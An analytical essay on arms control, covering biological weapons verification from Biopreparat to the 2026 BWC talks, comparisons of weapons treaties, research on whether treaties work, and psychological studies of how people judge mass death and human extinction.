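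Biopreparat was harder to detect because its sites looked like ordinary drug factories and research institutes. Western governments learned what it was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. In January 1991 British and American experts, who knew from him what to look for, visited four sites. They found production equipment that seemed far too large for making vaccines. At one site they saw dents in a steel test chamber, which their hosts said workmen had made by hammering at a door that did not fit. The visitors left convinced that the Soviet Union was breaking the ban, but without evidence that would have forced it to confess.

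Iraq is the best test of what stronger inspection powers might have achieved. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors could go almost anywhere in the country. They visited its main germ weapons plant that year, but Iraq said the plant made animal feed, and the inspectors could not prove otherwise until 1995. Their best clue was that Iraq had bought far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Iraq then admitted producing germs for weapons, but did not admit filling bombs and warheads with them until after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan.

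In the repeated game of secret cheating, restraint survives with the original payoffs if cheating stays hidden for four years. The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat for 14 years after the treaty came into force. If cheating stays hidden for 14 rounds, a state does better to comply only when cheating brings less than about 3.6 a round, against 3 for restraint. Inspectors like those in Iraq might therefore have made a difference, but no government would accept them unless it had just lost a war. For restraint to hold, discovery must also lead to some punishment. The United States did not resume making germ weapons when it learned about Biopreparat, and it had good reasons not to.

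Inspections might have helped more by reassuring the Soviet side. Alibek said he and his colleagues believed the United States had secretly continued its own programme. In December 1991 he toured American sites, including the former weapons centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and saw that the programme had ended. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards and emigrated to the United States. We can't know whether a similar tour in 1973 would have changed any minds in Moscow, where other officials may have wanted the weapons anyway.

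### The protocol of 2001

The discoveries in the Soviet Union and Iraq persuaded many governments that the treaty needed some form of verification. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts studied 21 possible measures, from satellite pictures to samples taken inside laboratories. They concluded that none would be enough alone but that some combinations could be useful. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages.

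Under the draft, members would have declared their biological defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have sent staff to randomly chosen declared sites. A member could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious site, but a majority of the organisation's council would have had to approve it. Investigations would therefore have been harder to start than challenge inspections under the chemical treaty, which need no approval.

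On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no amount of rewording would save it. It gave three main reasons:

- Peaceful and hostile work use the same equipment, and a small laboratory can do dangerous things, so visits would seldom catch a cheat.
- Visitors might learn drug companies' trade secrets or the weak points in American defences against germs.
- A cheat that passed inspection would look innocent, and other countries would relax when they shouldn't.

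The dual-use problem can lead even fairly accurate inspectors to suspect many innocent laboratories. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors visit 1,000 laboratories, two of which hide weapons work. They correctly suspect a guilty laboratory nine times out of ten and wrongly suspect an innocent one once in twenty. They would suspect about 50 innocent laboratories and about two guilty ones. Further visits could clear many of the 50, but each could start another argument about access.

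The protocol's supporters, including Washington's European allies, replied that nobody had promised certainty. They argued that declarations and visits would make a large programme like Biopreparat harder to hide, because its managers would need a convincing cover story for every building. Britain and other countries had held trial visits at working sites and reported that hosts could protect their secrets. The draft also let the host decide how much visitors saw. Critics of the American position, such as Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a biologist who led a group of scientists working on the treaty, added that American negotiators had helped to weaken the measures their government now called too weak.

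The American argument that inspectors would miss cheating has held up better than the argument that they would expose trade secrets. Drug companies already admit safety regulators, and the chemical industry had accepted inspectors without obvious harm. But inspections that miss most cheating can still be worth having if governments understand that a clean report proves little.

In early September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could have produced germs. The government said both projects were defensive and meant to find out what an enemy could do. If inspectors had found the same things in Iran, American officials would probably not have accepted that explanation.

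A few weeks later somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, who killed himself before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, the spores came from a site that any inspection system would have approved. In December the United States proposed ending the protocol negotiations for good, and they have never resumed.

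### Four officials and a yearly form

The convention's only permanent staff are a support unit in Geneva, which organises meetings and collects forms but has no power to investigate anyone. The unit had three officials until 2022, when members agreed to pay for a fourth. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The OPCW, by comparison, employs about 500 people and spends around €70 million a year.

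The forms are yearly reports in which members describe their high-security laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease. CBW Events (2025) reports that a record 117 members sent one in 2025, the sixth record in a row. More than a third still sent nothing, and nobody checks the reports that arrive. The Soviet Union filled in these forms from 1987, while Biopreparat was still working on weapons.

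Members have rarely used their right to complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, alleging that the United States was running germ weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. In the Carnegie Endowment commentary *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) describes such claims as disinformation and compares the convention to a gentleman's agreement.

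### The talks of 2026 and Trump's proposal

In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention and gave it 60 working days over four years. It failed to finish in December 2025. Delegates had only just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft report from the chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, when time ran out, according to CBW Events (2025). By the end of the August 2026 session they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026).

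That percentage overstates the progress. Any member can block the report, and agreement on individual paragraphs isn't binding until all members accept the whole text. Even then, the report would only recommend setting up a panel of scientific advisers, a body to help poorer members, and another working group to discuss verification, so there would still be no verification system.

Delegates disagree about what that group should discuss. Some insist that verification must be legally binding, while others also want to consider voluntary measures. In February the United States proposed looking only at the articles that ban making or keeping the weapons and require members to get rid of existing stocks. Other members want to check every article, including the one that promises them access to peaceful biotechnology. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports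 that export controls are also deeply contested, because some members want easier access to materials and others want to keep the right to refuse a sale. Most delegations broadly support the package, but CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two that have recently objected.

The group's last scheduled week began on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports. If the talks fail, Guthrie expects many governments to refuse to pay for four more years of them. Some delegates have begun to ask whether they could do more under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of germ weapons.

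The United States had seemed to change its position on verification in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. Fluegel doubts that AI could solve the verification problem alone, but thought diplomats should act on the president's interest before it faded.

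Little came of the plan. The Trench, a disarmament blog, found that the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no government paper explained it. On 15 December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, a senior American official, discussed the plan at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly forms, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not mention it when he returned to verification at the end. When the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper before delegates was from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities.

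AI might help inspectors, for example by spotting odd patterns in purchases like Iraq's. But it can only analyze information that governments hand over or that others can collect, and Trump did not say in his speech who would have to hand over what.

### Why so few states seem to have germ weapons

No government admits to having biological weapons. The US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes, which both deny, and has voiced suspicions about China and Iran. Even if all four have such programmes, they are far fewer than the countries that could make the weapons, and Guthrie gives the convention much of the credit for this.

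Poor military value is at least as good an explanation for most countries. The American papers of 1969 are unusually strong evidence for it, because officials wrote them in secret for colleagues who had to decide whether to keep the weapons. Armies want a weapon that works predictably and does not infect their own side. Countries with nuclear weapons also have another way to threaten mass death.

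But the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and still employed tens of thousands of people to make germ weapons. Fear of a secret American programme may partly explain this, as may the ambitions of the scientists and officials who ran the Soviet one. Soviet leaders thought the weapons were worth having. Neither the treaty nor the norm stopped them, although the trouble they took to hide their programme suggests they expected other people to be disgusted by it.

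The count may also be low partly because some programmes remain secret. Defectors exposed much of what outsiders know about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. South Africa ran a smaller one in the 1980s, and its details came out only after apartheid ended. A government that has had no defectors and no revolution could be hiding a programme now. The record therefore can't establish that nearly everyone obeys the ban, but it does show that no government has openly defended such weapons since the treaty came into force, and that nobody has used them on a large scale in war since Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War.

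Groups other than states have also struggled to make biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious sect with some trained scientists, tried in the early 1990s. Its attempts are not known to have killed anyone, and in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin instead, killing more than a dozen people. The treaty requires members to outlaw such work on their territory, but the sect seems to have failed because the science was hard. Guterres warned the delegates in Geneva that AI and biotechnology are making the means to develop such weapons easier to obtain.

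## What the weapons agreements have in common, and whether a change of worldview came first

The three main weapons treaties each have more than 185 members, and each has had members that broke it. They differ in how much armies want the weapons they cover, how easily outsiders can detect those weapons, and what happens to a state that cheats.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
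| **Military value** | Very high, mainly as a deterrent | Low against protected troops, high against people without masks | Low for most armies, because the effects are slow and hard to control |
| **Ease of detection** | Good for declared material, poor for hidden plants | Good for declared stocks, poor for hidden ones | Poor, because ordinary laboratories can hide the work |
| **Capable states** | Nine have the bomb, and a few dozen more could probably build one | Most countries with a chemical industry | Almost any industrial country |
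| **Penalties** | UN sanctions, subject to a veto; pressure from allies | Loss of voting rights; sanctions by individual countries; American strikes on Syria | A complaint to the Security Council, which has never led to a penalty |
| **Benefits for members** | Peaceful nuclear technology and assurance about neighbours | Freer trade in chemicals and help with peaceful chemistry | A disputed promise of access to biotechnology |
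| **Public revulsion** | Divided: many Americans would support a strike in some wars | Strong and long-standing | Strong: no government openly defends the weapons |

Three cases can't show which condition matters most, but they count against some simple explanations. Biological weapons are the hardest of the three to detect, yet they have not spread furthest, as they should have if ease of detection decided everything. Nuclear weapons are the only ones that a treaty lets some members keep, even though the fewest states could build them. This counts against the idea that a weapon is always easier to ban when few states can build it.

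Military value best fits the pattern of which weapons states have agreed to give up. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, weigh it against a weapon's "perceived horribleness". Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but the states that have them have been much less willing to give them up because they are much more useful. Revulsion is also hard to separate from usefulness, since people find it easier to condemn a weapon that their country doesn't need.

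Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five arrangements: the nuclear inspectorate, the START treaties, the chemical and biological conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their exports of arms and dual-use goods. In all five, at least one country broke the rules or stood accused of undermining them. Wasil and colleagues draw five lessons for AI:

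- An agreement needs strong verification.
- Its governing body should give extra power to the most technically advanced countries but also represent every region. For example, 13 of the 35 seats on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology.
- Inspection has to balance openness against the protection of secrets.
- The rules must keep up with new technology.
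- Members should get something in return for joining.

These lessons can conflict. Giving every member a veto makes joining less risky, but it also makes the rules harder to update. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, and other countries have accused Russia of blocking changes to the Arrangement's export lists.

Iran's behaviour after the 2015 nuclear deal supports the last lesson. Iran had accepted limits and close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, but inspections continued. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors confirmed that Iran kept to the deal at first, but it complied less as the sanctions tightened.

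*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), a study for OpenAI's policy research team, examined verification under three types of nuclear treaty. The strongest widely used system for each type has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems did. That is encouraging, but an unknown failure is possible, since governments learned how far Iraq's bomb programme had gone only after a war. A state that plans to cheat may also refuse the strongest inspections, which would make those inspections look more effective than they are.

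### Forty-four attempts at arms control

Scharre and Lamberth also list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient India to 2008, and judge how each had fared by 2022. They call an attempt successful if it restrained what states did. For three of the ancient rules, nobody knows whether armies obeyed them. Of the other 41 attempts, 12 failed, were short-lived or eventually collapsed, and 29 had at least some success.

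That is a better record than a sceptic would expect, but many of the successes required states to give up little. Governments kept weapons off the moon and nuclear weapons off the seabed, where few of them wanted to put any. Japan's shoguns effectively stopped the production of firearms for about 250 years, but they were protecting their own power in a country they already ruled. The list also leaves out some plans that failed before anyone signed them, including the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy.

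Whether states keep a weapons ban probably depends more on how useful the weapon is than on how much it offends against human dignity, though the list allows only a rough test. Of the rules with a known outcome, 13 aimed at least partly to prevent unnecessary suffering, and 12 of those had some success. Another ten aimed to protect civilians but not to prevent unnecessary suffering, and only five of those had any success. Killing civilians surely offends against human dignity at least as much as wounding soldiers cruelly, so dignity is unlikely to explain the difference. The likelier explanation is that armies lose little by giving up a bullet that leaves glass in the body, whereas bombing cities and sinking merchant ships can help them win.

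Practical difficulties mattered too. Before the Second World War, the rules required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew on board before sinking it. Germany tried to follow such rules early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, as Lamberth and Scharre explain.

Land mines show how the value of a weapon can change. A 1980 agreement to regulate their use failed. The complete ban of 1997 did much better, and states have destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines from their arsenals since then. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty. They left because they had more reason to think they might need mines, not because they had decided mines were less cruel.

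### Whether treaties usually work

Weapons treaties are a tiny share of the more than 250,000 treaties in the world. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research on whether treaties achieve their aims. Over ten years they searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. They concluded, in the words of their paper's title, that "international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects".

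The exceptions were treaties on trade and finance and treaties with enforcement mechanisms. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that enforcement could make treaties in other fields more effective. Enforcement is also the main feature negotiators can change. According to a later commentary, *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, Hoffman and colleagues think successful treaties work through socialisation and norms as well as long-term legal mechanisms.

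This finding is a reason not to assume that a signed treaty works, but it is hard to apply to weapons bans. Researchers often measure a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members, and almost every country belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which leaves very few non-members to compare. A ban may also make a weapon less acceptable in countries that never joined. Members and non-members would then behave alike, and the comparison would show no effect even though the treaty had one.

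The evidence for enforcement has another weakness. Governments may accept penalties only for breaking rules they already intend to keep, so treaties with penalties might have done well without them.

### States that sign what they already mean to do

Suppose 80 of the world's 100 states have no use for a weapon and 20 want it. All 80 join a treaty banning it, and so do five of the 20. Two of those five give the weapon up because of the treaty. Then 82 of the 85 members comply, more than 96 per cent, while all 15 non-members build the weapon. The treaty looks extremely effective, although it has changed the behaviour of only two states.

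In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, the political scientist von Stein (2005) asks whether states comply with a treaty because they signed it or because of whatever led them to sign it. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Because sick people take it and healthy people don't, nobody can tell how much of the difference between them is due to the drug.

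Her example is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict ordinary payments abroad, such as an importer's purchase of foreign currency to pay a supplier. An earlier study had found that these countries were up to 27 per cent less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein examined up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 and found that most of the change came before they signed. The share restricting payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signing. The Fund usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed their restrictions. She concludes that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

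Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them. A government might sign willingly and find the promise inconvenient years later. They also object that von Stein's statistical method relies on strong assumptions. A government may also change its policy to qualify for a treaty, so the treaty can have an effect before the government signs it. But this dispute concerns finance, one of the two fields in which Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties work, so even their positive findings are open to doubt.

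American policy on chemical and biological weapons fits von Stein's account. The United States had decided to give up its biological weapons, and most of its old chemical ones, years before the treaties banning them opened for signature. Soviet policy does not fit, because the Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty and then enlarged its programme.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the hardest case to explain by selection alone. Even if both governments already wanted fewer missiles, neither was ready to destroy all of its own while the other kept its arsenal. The treaty let each side destroy its missiles on the condition that the other did too, and inspectors confirmed that both had. A treaty can therefore matter even when every member wants the result, as in a trust dilemma.

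### Whether agreement needs a disaster

Disasters can make governments more willing to accept limits, but not reliably. States banned gas shells in 1899 without any disaster to prompt them. After the gas attacks of the First World War, they took seven years to agree on the Geneva Protocol. In 1988 Iraq gassed Halabja. The following January, 149 countries met in Paris and condemned chemical weapons, but they needed four more years and the end of the Cold War to conclude a full ban.

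The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought faster results. The United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within a year they had set up a direct line between their leaders and, with Britain, signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958 but stalled over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. The negotiators avoided that disagreement, which the crisis had not settled, by leaving out underground tests, the hardest to detect from abroad. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Public fear of radioactive fallout had given them a separate reason to stop testing in the open air.

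The sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013 had the quickest effect of all: Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty within weeks. But the United States was also threatening to bomb Syria, and the treaty and its inspectorate already existed. Later gas attacks in Syria had no comparable result, and the American anthrax letters of 2001 didn't revive the talks on inspecting laboratories.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding rules on AI close to impossible for now. They suggest that a disaster such as a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over an AI system might change that, though only briefly.

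They think four things determine whether a crisis leads to effective rules:

- People must see the event as a shared crisis and not an isolated failure.
- Somebody must have the recognised authority to act quickly.
- Institutions must already exist to turn decisions into action.
- The main parties must have similar enough interests to keep the new rules in place.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 met these conditions fairly well. It hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries were already in place. Governments agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. But poorer countries had little say in those rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues consider this a warning for states that don't prepare. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine also led governments to negotiate binding agreements on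 nuclear safety through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable, and give their AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis. They also want technical means of shutting models down and private channels between rival governments. This advice is sensible even for someone who doubts that a crisis will help, because most of it would be useful without one.

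The best examples given by Wilkinson and colleagues differ from an arms race. No government wants a burning reactor or a run on its banks, so those crises showed governments a danger but no advantage to pursue. The bombing of Hiroshima also showed them a military advantage, and within weeks Stalin had ordered a much larger effort to build a Soviet bomb. An AI disaster that demonstrated AI's military value might similarly speed up the race. A complete loss of control might leave nobody in a position to negotiate afterwards. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that crises have not reliably produced good governance.

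### Einstein's new thinking and the Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima many scientists called for a change of worldview. In March 1946 Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and others published a book of essays, *One World or None*. That May, Einstein wrote in an appeal for funds that the atom had changed everything "save our modes of thinking". He wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to found a world government with its own armed forces.

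The American government produced a plan of its own in March 1946. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the work, and Oppenheimer supplied much of the science. Their report concluded that inspectors could not keep control while individual countries owned plants that could make bomb material. It proposed that an international authority own or manage the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any country that built such a plant would be breaking the rules, so nobody would have to judge its motives. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized those on its territory, others would know at once and have time to respond.

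President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added the conditions that punishment for violations must be certain and that no country could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy the bombs first and work out controls afterwards. His proposal also kept the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

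The two countries' interests explain the failure well. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Even if the Americans had later destroyed their bombs, they would have known how to build more. Foreign managers might also have discovered targets for American bombers, which is again Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspectors who see too much. The United States would not give up its bombs in return for only a promise.

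Circumstances were otherwise unusually favourable. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that atomic energy emerged at the end of a catastrophic war, after the world had seen the bomb destroy cities. Governments may have to deal with future technologies before anyone has seen such harm. Many ordinary people were also ready for radical change. In an August 1946 Gallup poll, slightly more than half of Americans favoured turning the United Nations into a world government that controlled every country's armed forces, including their own.

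A defender of the exceptionalism claim could reply that the plan failed because Truman and Stalin had not changed their thinking. The events of 1946 are consistent with that reply, and show only that support from famous scientists and a sympathetic public was not enough to make the plan succeed.

But Einstein wanted people to give humanity the loyalty they gave to their nations. In a 1955 manifesto, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked readers to see themselves as members of "a biological species which has had a remarkable history" and might now disappear. In other words, they wanted people to stop assuming that the species was safe, but to go on valuing it highly.

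### Gorbachev's new thinking

Mikhail Gorbachev's "new thinking" is the best evidence that a change of worldview can lead to arms control. Soviet doctrine had long treated peaceful coexistence with capitalist countries as a form of class struggle. Gorbachev put values common to all people above the interests of any class, reasoning that nuclear weapons had set a limit to class struggle because no class would survive a nuclear war. Some of his colleagues took the change seriously enough to resist it. In August 1988 Yegor Ligachev, one of the most powerful men in the Communist Party, publicly insisted that international relations were still about class.

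Gorbachev's policies changed too. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests for about a year and a half, although the United States continued its own. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, without asking for anything in return.

Gorbachev also had strong economic reasons to seek agreement, but they didn't force him to. Soviet growth had nearly stalled, the armed forces consumed a very large share of the country's output, and the price of oil, its main export, roughly halved in 1986. Any Soviet leader would have wanted a cheaper foreign policy. But the economy was already stagnating in 1983, when Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. North Korea later built nuclear weapons while it was far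 poorer than the Soviet Union.

Military interests explain more of the INF Treaty than the unequal cuts suggest. Gorbachev gave up more missiles than the United States did, but in return he removed a more serious threat to his country. The Soviet missiles could not reach the United States, while the American ones in Europe could hit Soviet territory within minutes.

Gorbachev's new thinking, with its commitment to common human values, did not stop the largest known violation of the biological treaty. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet germ weapons organisation, continued its work while he was in power. People disagree about how much he knew.

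The new thinking probably made its biggest difference to openness. Gorbachev accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. In 1989, after years of Soviet denials, his government admitted that a large radar station at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Economic need is a weaker explanation for this openness, because a poor country can cut its forces without admitting violations.

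Even so, Gorbachev extended his loyalty from one class to all of humanity without lowering humanity's place in nature, as critics of human exceptionalism ask people to do. President Reagan made a similar appeal in 1987, when he told the United Nations that the world's differences would quickly vanish if people faced an alien threat. He imagined people uniting around the humanity that distinguished them from the aliens.

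Gorbachev gave up one form of human exceptionalism, the assumption that the species is safe. His case supports the claim that fear for the species can encourage restraint, but not that people must stop believing humans have special worth before they will show it.

### Restraint without a new worldview

President Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons in 1969 did not depend on a change of worldview. He spoke publicly of a danger to mankind, but his advisers' secret paper was based on practical reasons.

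The decision was unilateral, so it shows only that one state can restrain itself without changing its worldview. The ABM Treaty of 1972 shows that rivals can do so together. Nixon signed it with Leonid Brezhnev, whose government still regarded coexistence as a form of class struggle. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the treaty, but neither country built a nationwide missile defence in the 30 years before the United States withdrew in 2002. Even by the account of Trachtenberg, a sceptic, the treaty restrained something of military value.

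This is strong evidence against the claim that people must give up human exceptionalism before global governance can work. A defender of the claim could answer that the treaty was not effective, because both countries could still destroy each other. But if an agreement must remove the danger altogether to be effective, none of the nuclear agreements was effective, including those Gorbachev signed, and there is no example of a change of worldview that was enough to make nuclear governance work.

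## How people judge catastrophe and their own species

Governments have sometimes restrained themselves without changing how they saw humanity, but the treaty record can't show whether such a change would make people more willing to accept limits. Psychologists have tested parts of the argument, studying whether people respond too weakly to very large disasters and whether they think of humans as exempt from what happens to other species.

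### Birds in oil ponds

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon expected officials to use surveys to put a price on the damage, so it hired economists to test whether such surveys work. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers how much they would pay to stop migrating birds dying in ponds of waste oil. The survey gave the number of birds as 2,000 to one group, 20,000 to another and 200,000 to a third. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds.

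This is the standard example of scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern to grow little or not at all with the number of victims. A companion survey found a similar result for a programme against small oil spills and one against all spills.

The finding suited Exxon, which had reason to want courts to distrust such surveys. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, later wrote that Exxon had not influenced their choice of topics. But Desvousges recalled that they had picked the topics from a list Exxon sent out, and he thanked Exxon staff for guidance on "all aspects of the research". He also said the result surprised him, because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

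The survey may also exaggerate the effect. Each shopper saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with. Boyle points out that people in shops can compare alternatives before they choose, and he cites later work in which people who could compare responded more to scale. The questionnaires also described the largest loss, 200,000 birds, as about 2 per cent of the population, so all three losses may have seemed small. And someone who can spare $80 for wildlife might sensibly offer $80 however many birds are at stake.

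### Numbness to mass death

The psychologist Paul Slovic has long argued that people grow numb as the death toll rises. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* gives one explanation, that people's feelings respond to pictures and stories but hardly at all to numbers. A photograph of one hungry child can therefore raise more money than a statistic about a famine.

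In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues found that compassion may begin to decline when a second child is in danger. The decline reversed when the researchers described several children as a single unit.

In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people in Britain to imagine they were government ministers who could spend up to £100,000 on each of 12 flood protection projects. On average they gave about £13,200 to save one person in Britain, £14,900 to save five and £76,000 to save 10,812, which is only about £7 a life for the largest group. The spending limit explains much of that low figure, since even the full £100,000 would have come to about £9 a life. But it can't explain why participants gave hardly more for five lives than for one, because very few of them reached the limit for such small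 groups.

The same people then lay in a brain scanner and read headlines about real people in danger. Responses in some brain areas grew with the amount of money at risk in comparison trials, but shrank as the number of British lives at risk rose. The participants were mostly in their twenties, and almost half said they would vote Green, so they may not be typical even of Britain.

Small changes to a question can reduce the effect. In *Unit Asking*, Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that asked people what they would give to help one child before asking what they would give to help a whole group. Asking in this order raised donations, and it also worked for animals and the environment.

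Sagan and Valentino's survey about bombing Iran suggests that people are also numb to large death tolls when nuclear weapons cause them. Americans were only slightly less willing to drop the bomb when it would kill 2 million civilians instead of 100,000. But some respondents may have understood the difference and still put American soldiers' lives first.

### Why extinction does not seem uniquely bad

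The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the war with survivors was larger than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was larger, because only extinction also destroys everything later generations might have had.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested his guess with a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills 100 per cent. In a world of 8 billion, the first kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only deaths will therefore judge the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent to be larger, while people who care most about humanity's future will choose the step from 80 to 100 per cent, and so regard extinction as uniquely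 bad.

Each participant read one version of the question. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked "no catastrophe" as the best outcome and extinction as the worst.

| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| It kills zebras instead | 44 | 35 | not asked |
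| It leaves people unable to have children | 47 | 29 | not asked |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50 | 39 | not asked |
| It kills people, but survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the student one 196. The main results held in all three, although in the American sample the effect of the sterility version was too small to rule out chance. Schubert and colleagues also questioned 71 people who considered reducing such risks the most important cause. Of those who read the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad.

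People were more likely to think about the fate of the species when the victims were zebras than when they were human. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to people's strong feelings for human victims, which make them concentrate on the deaths and lose sight of what would come afterwards. Human exceptionalism, in the sense of a belief in the special worth of each human being, may therefore make extinction seem less distinctive.

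That matters little for most of the treaties, because someone who thinks the death of 80 per cent of humanity is nearly as bad as extinction still has an excellent reason to prevent a nuclear war. It matters more when governments have to choose between, for example, a danger that might kill a billion people and a less likely one that might kill everybody. It is also not obviously a mistake to care more about people alive now than about people who may never exist.

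### How likely and how urgent

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a median estimate of the chance of extinction within about a century of 5 per cent among 185 Americans and 15 per cent among 143 Chinese, a difference that could be due to chance. Both estimates are higher than one would expect if most people assumed that the species was safe. About seven in ten people in each country said extinction would be bad, and 92 per cent of the Americans thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk.

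These estimates depend on how researchers ask. In an earlier study, only about 3 per cent of participants expected extinction within 100 years. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely may still write "5 per cent" when asked for a number. Even so, respondents don't seem to take human survival for granted.

People seem to accept the danger without making it their top priority. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. The median American said extinction would have to be 30 per cent likely before it deserved the highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 per cent.

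Coleman and colleagues then tried to change those priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a threat to a city of one million people. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which they would put preventing it first from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But they gave preventing extinction no more priority over health care or education than the other half did.

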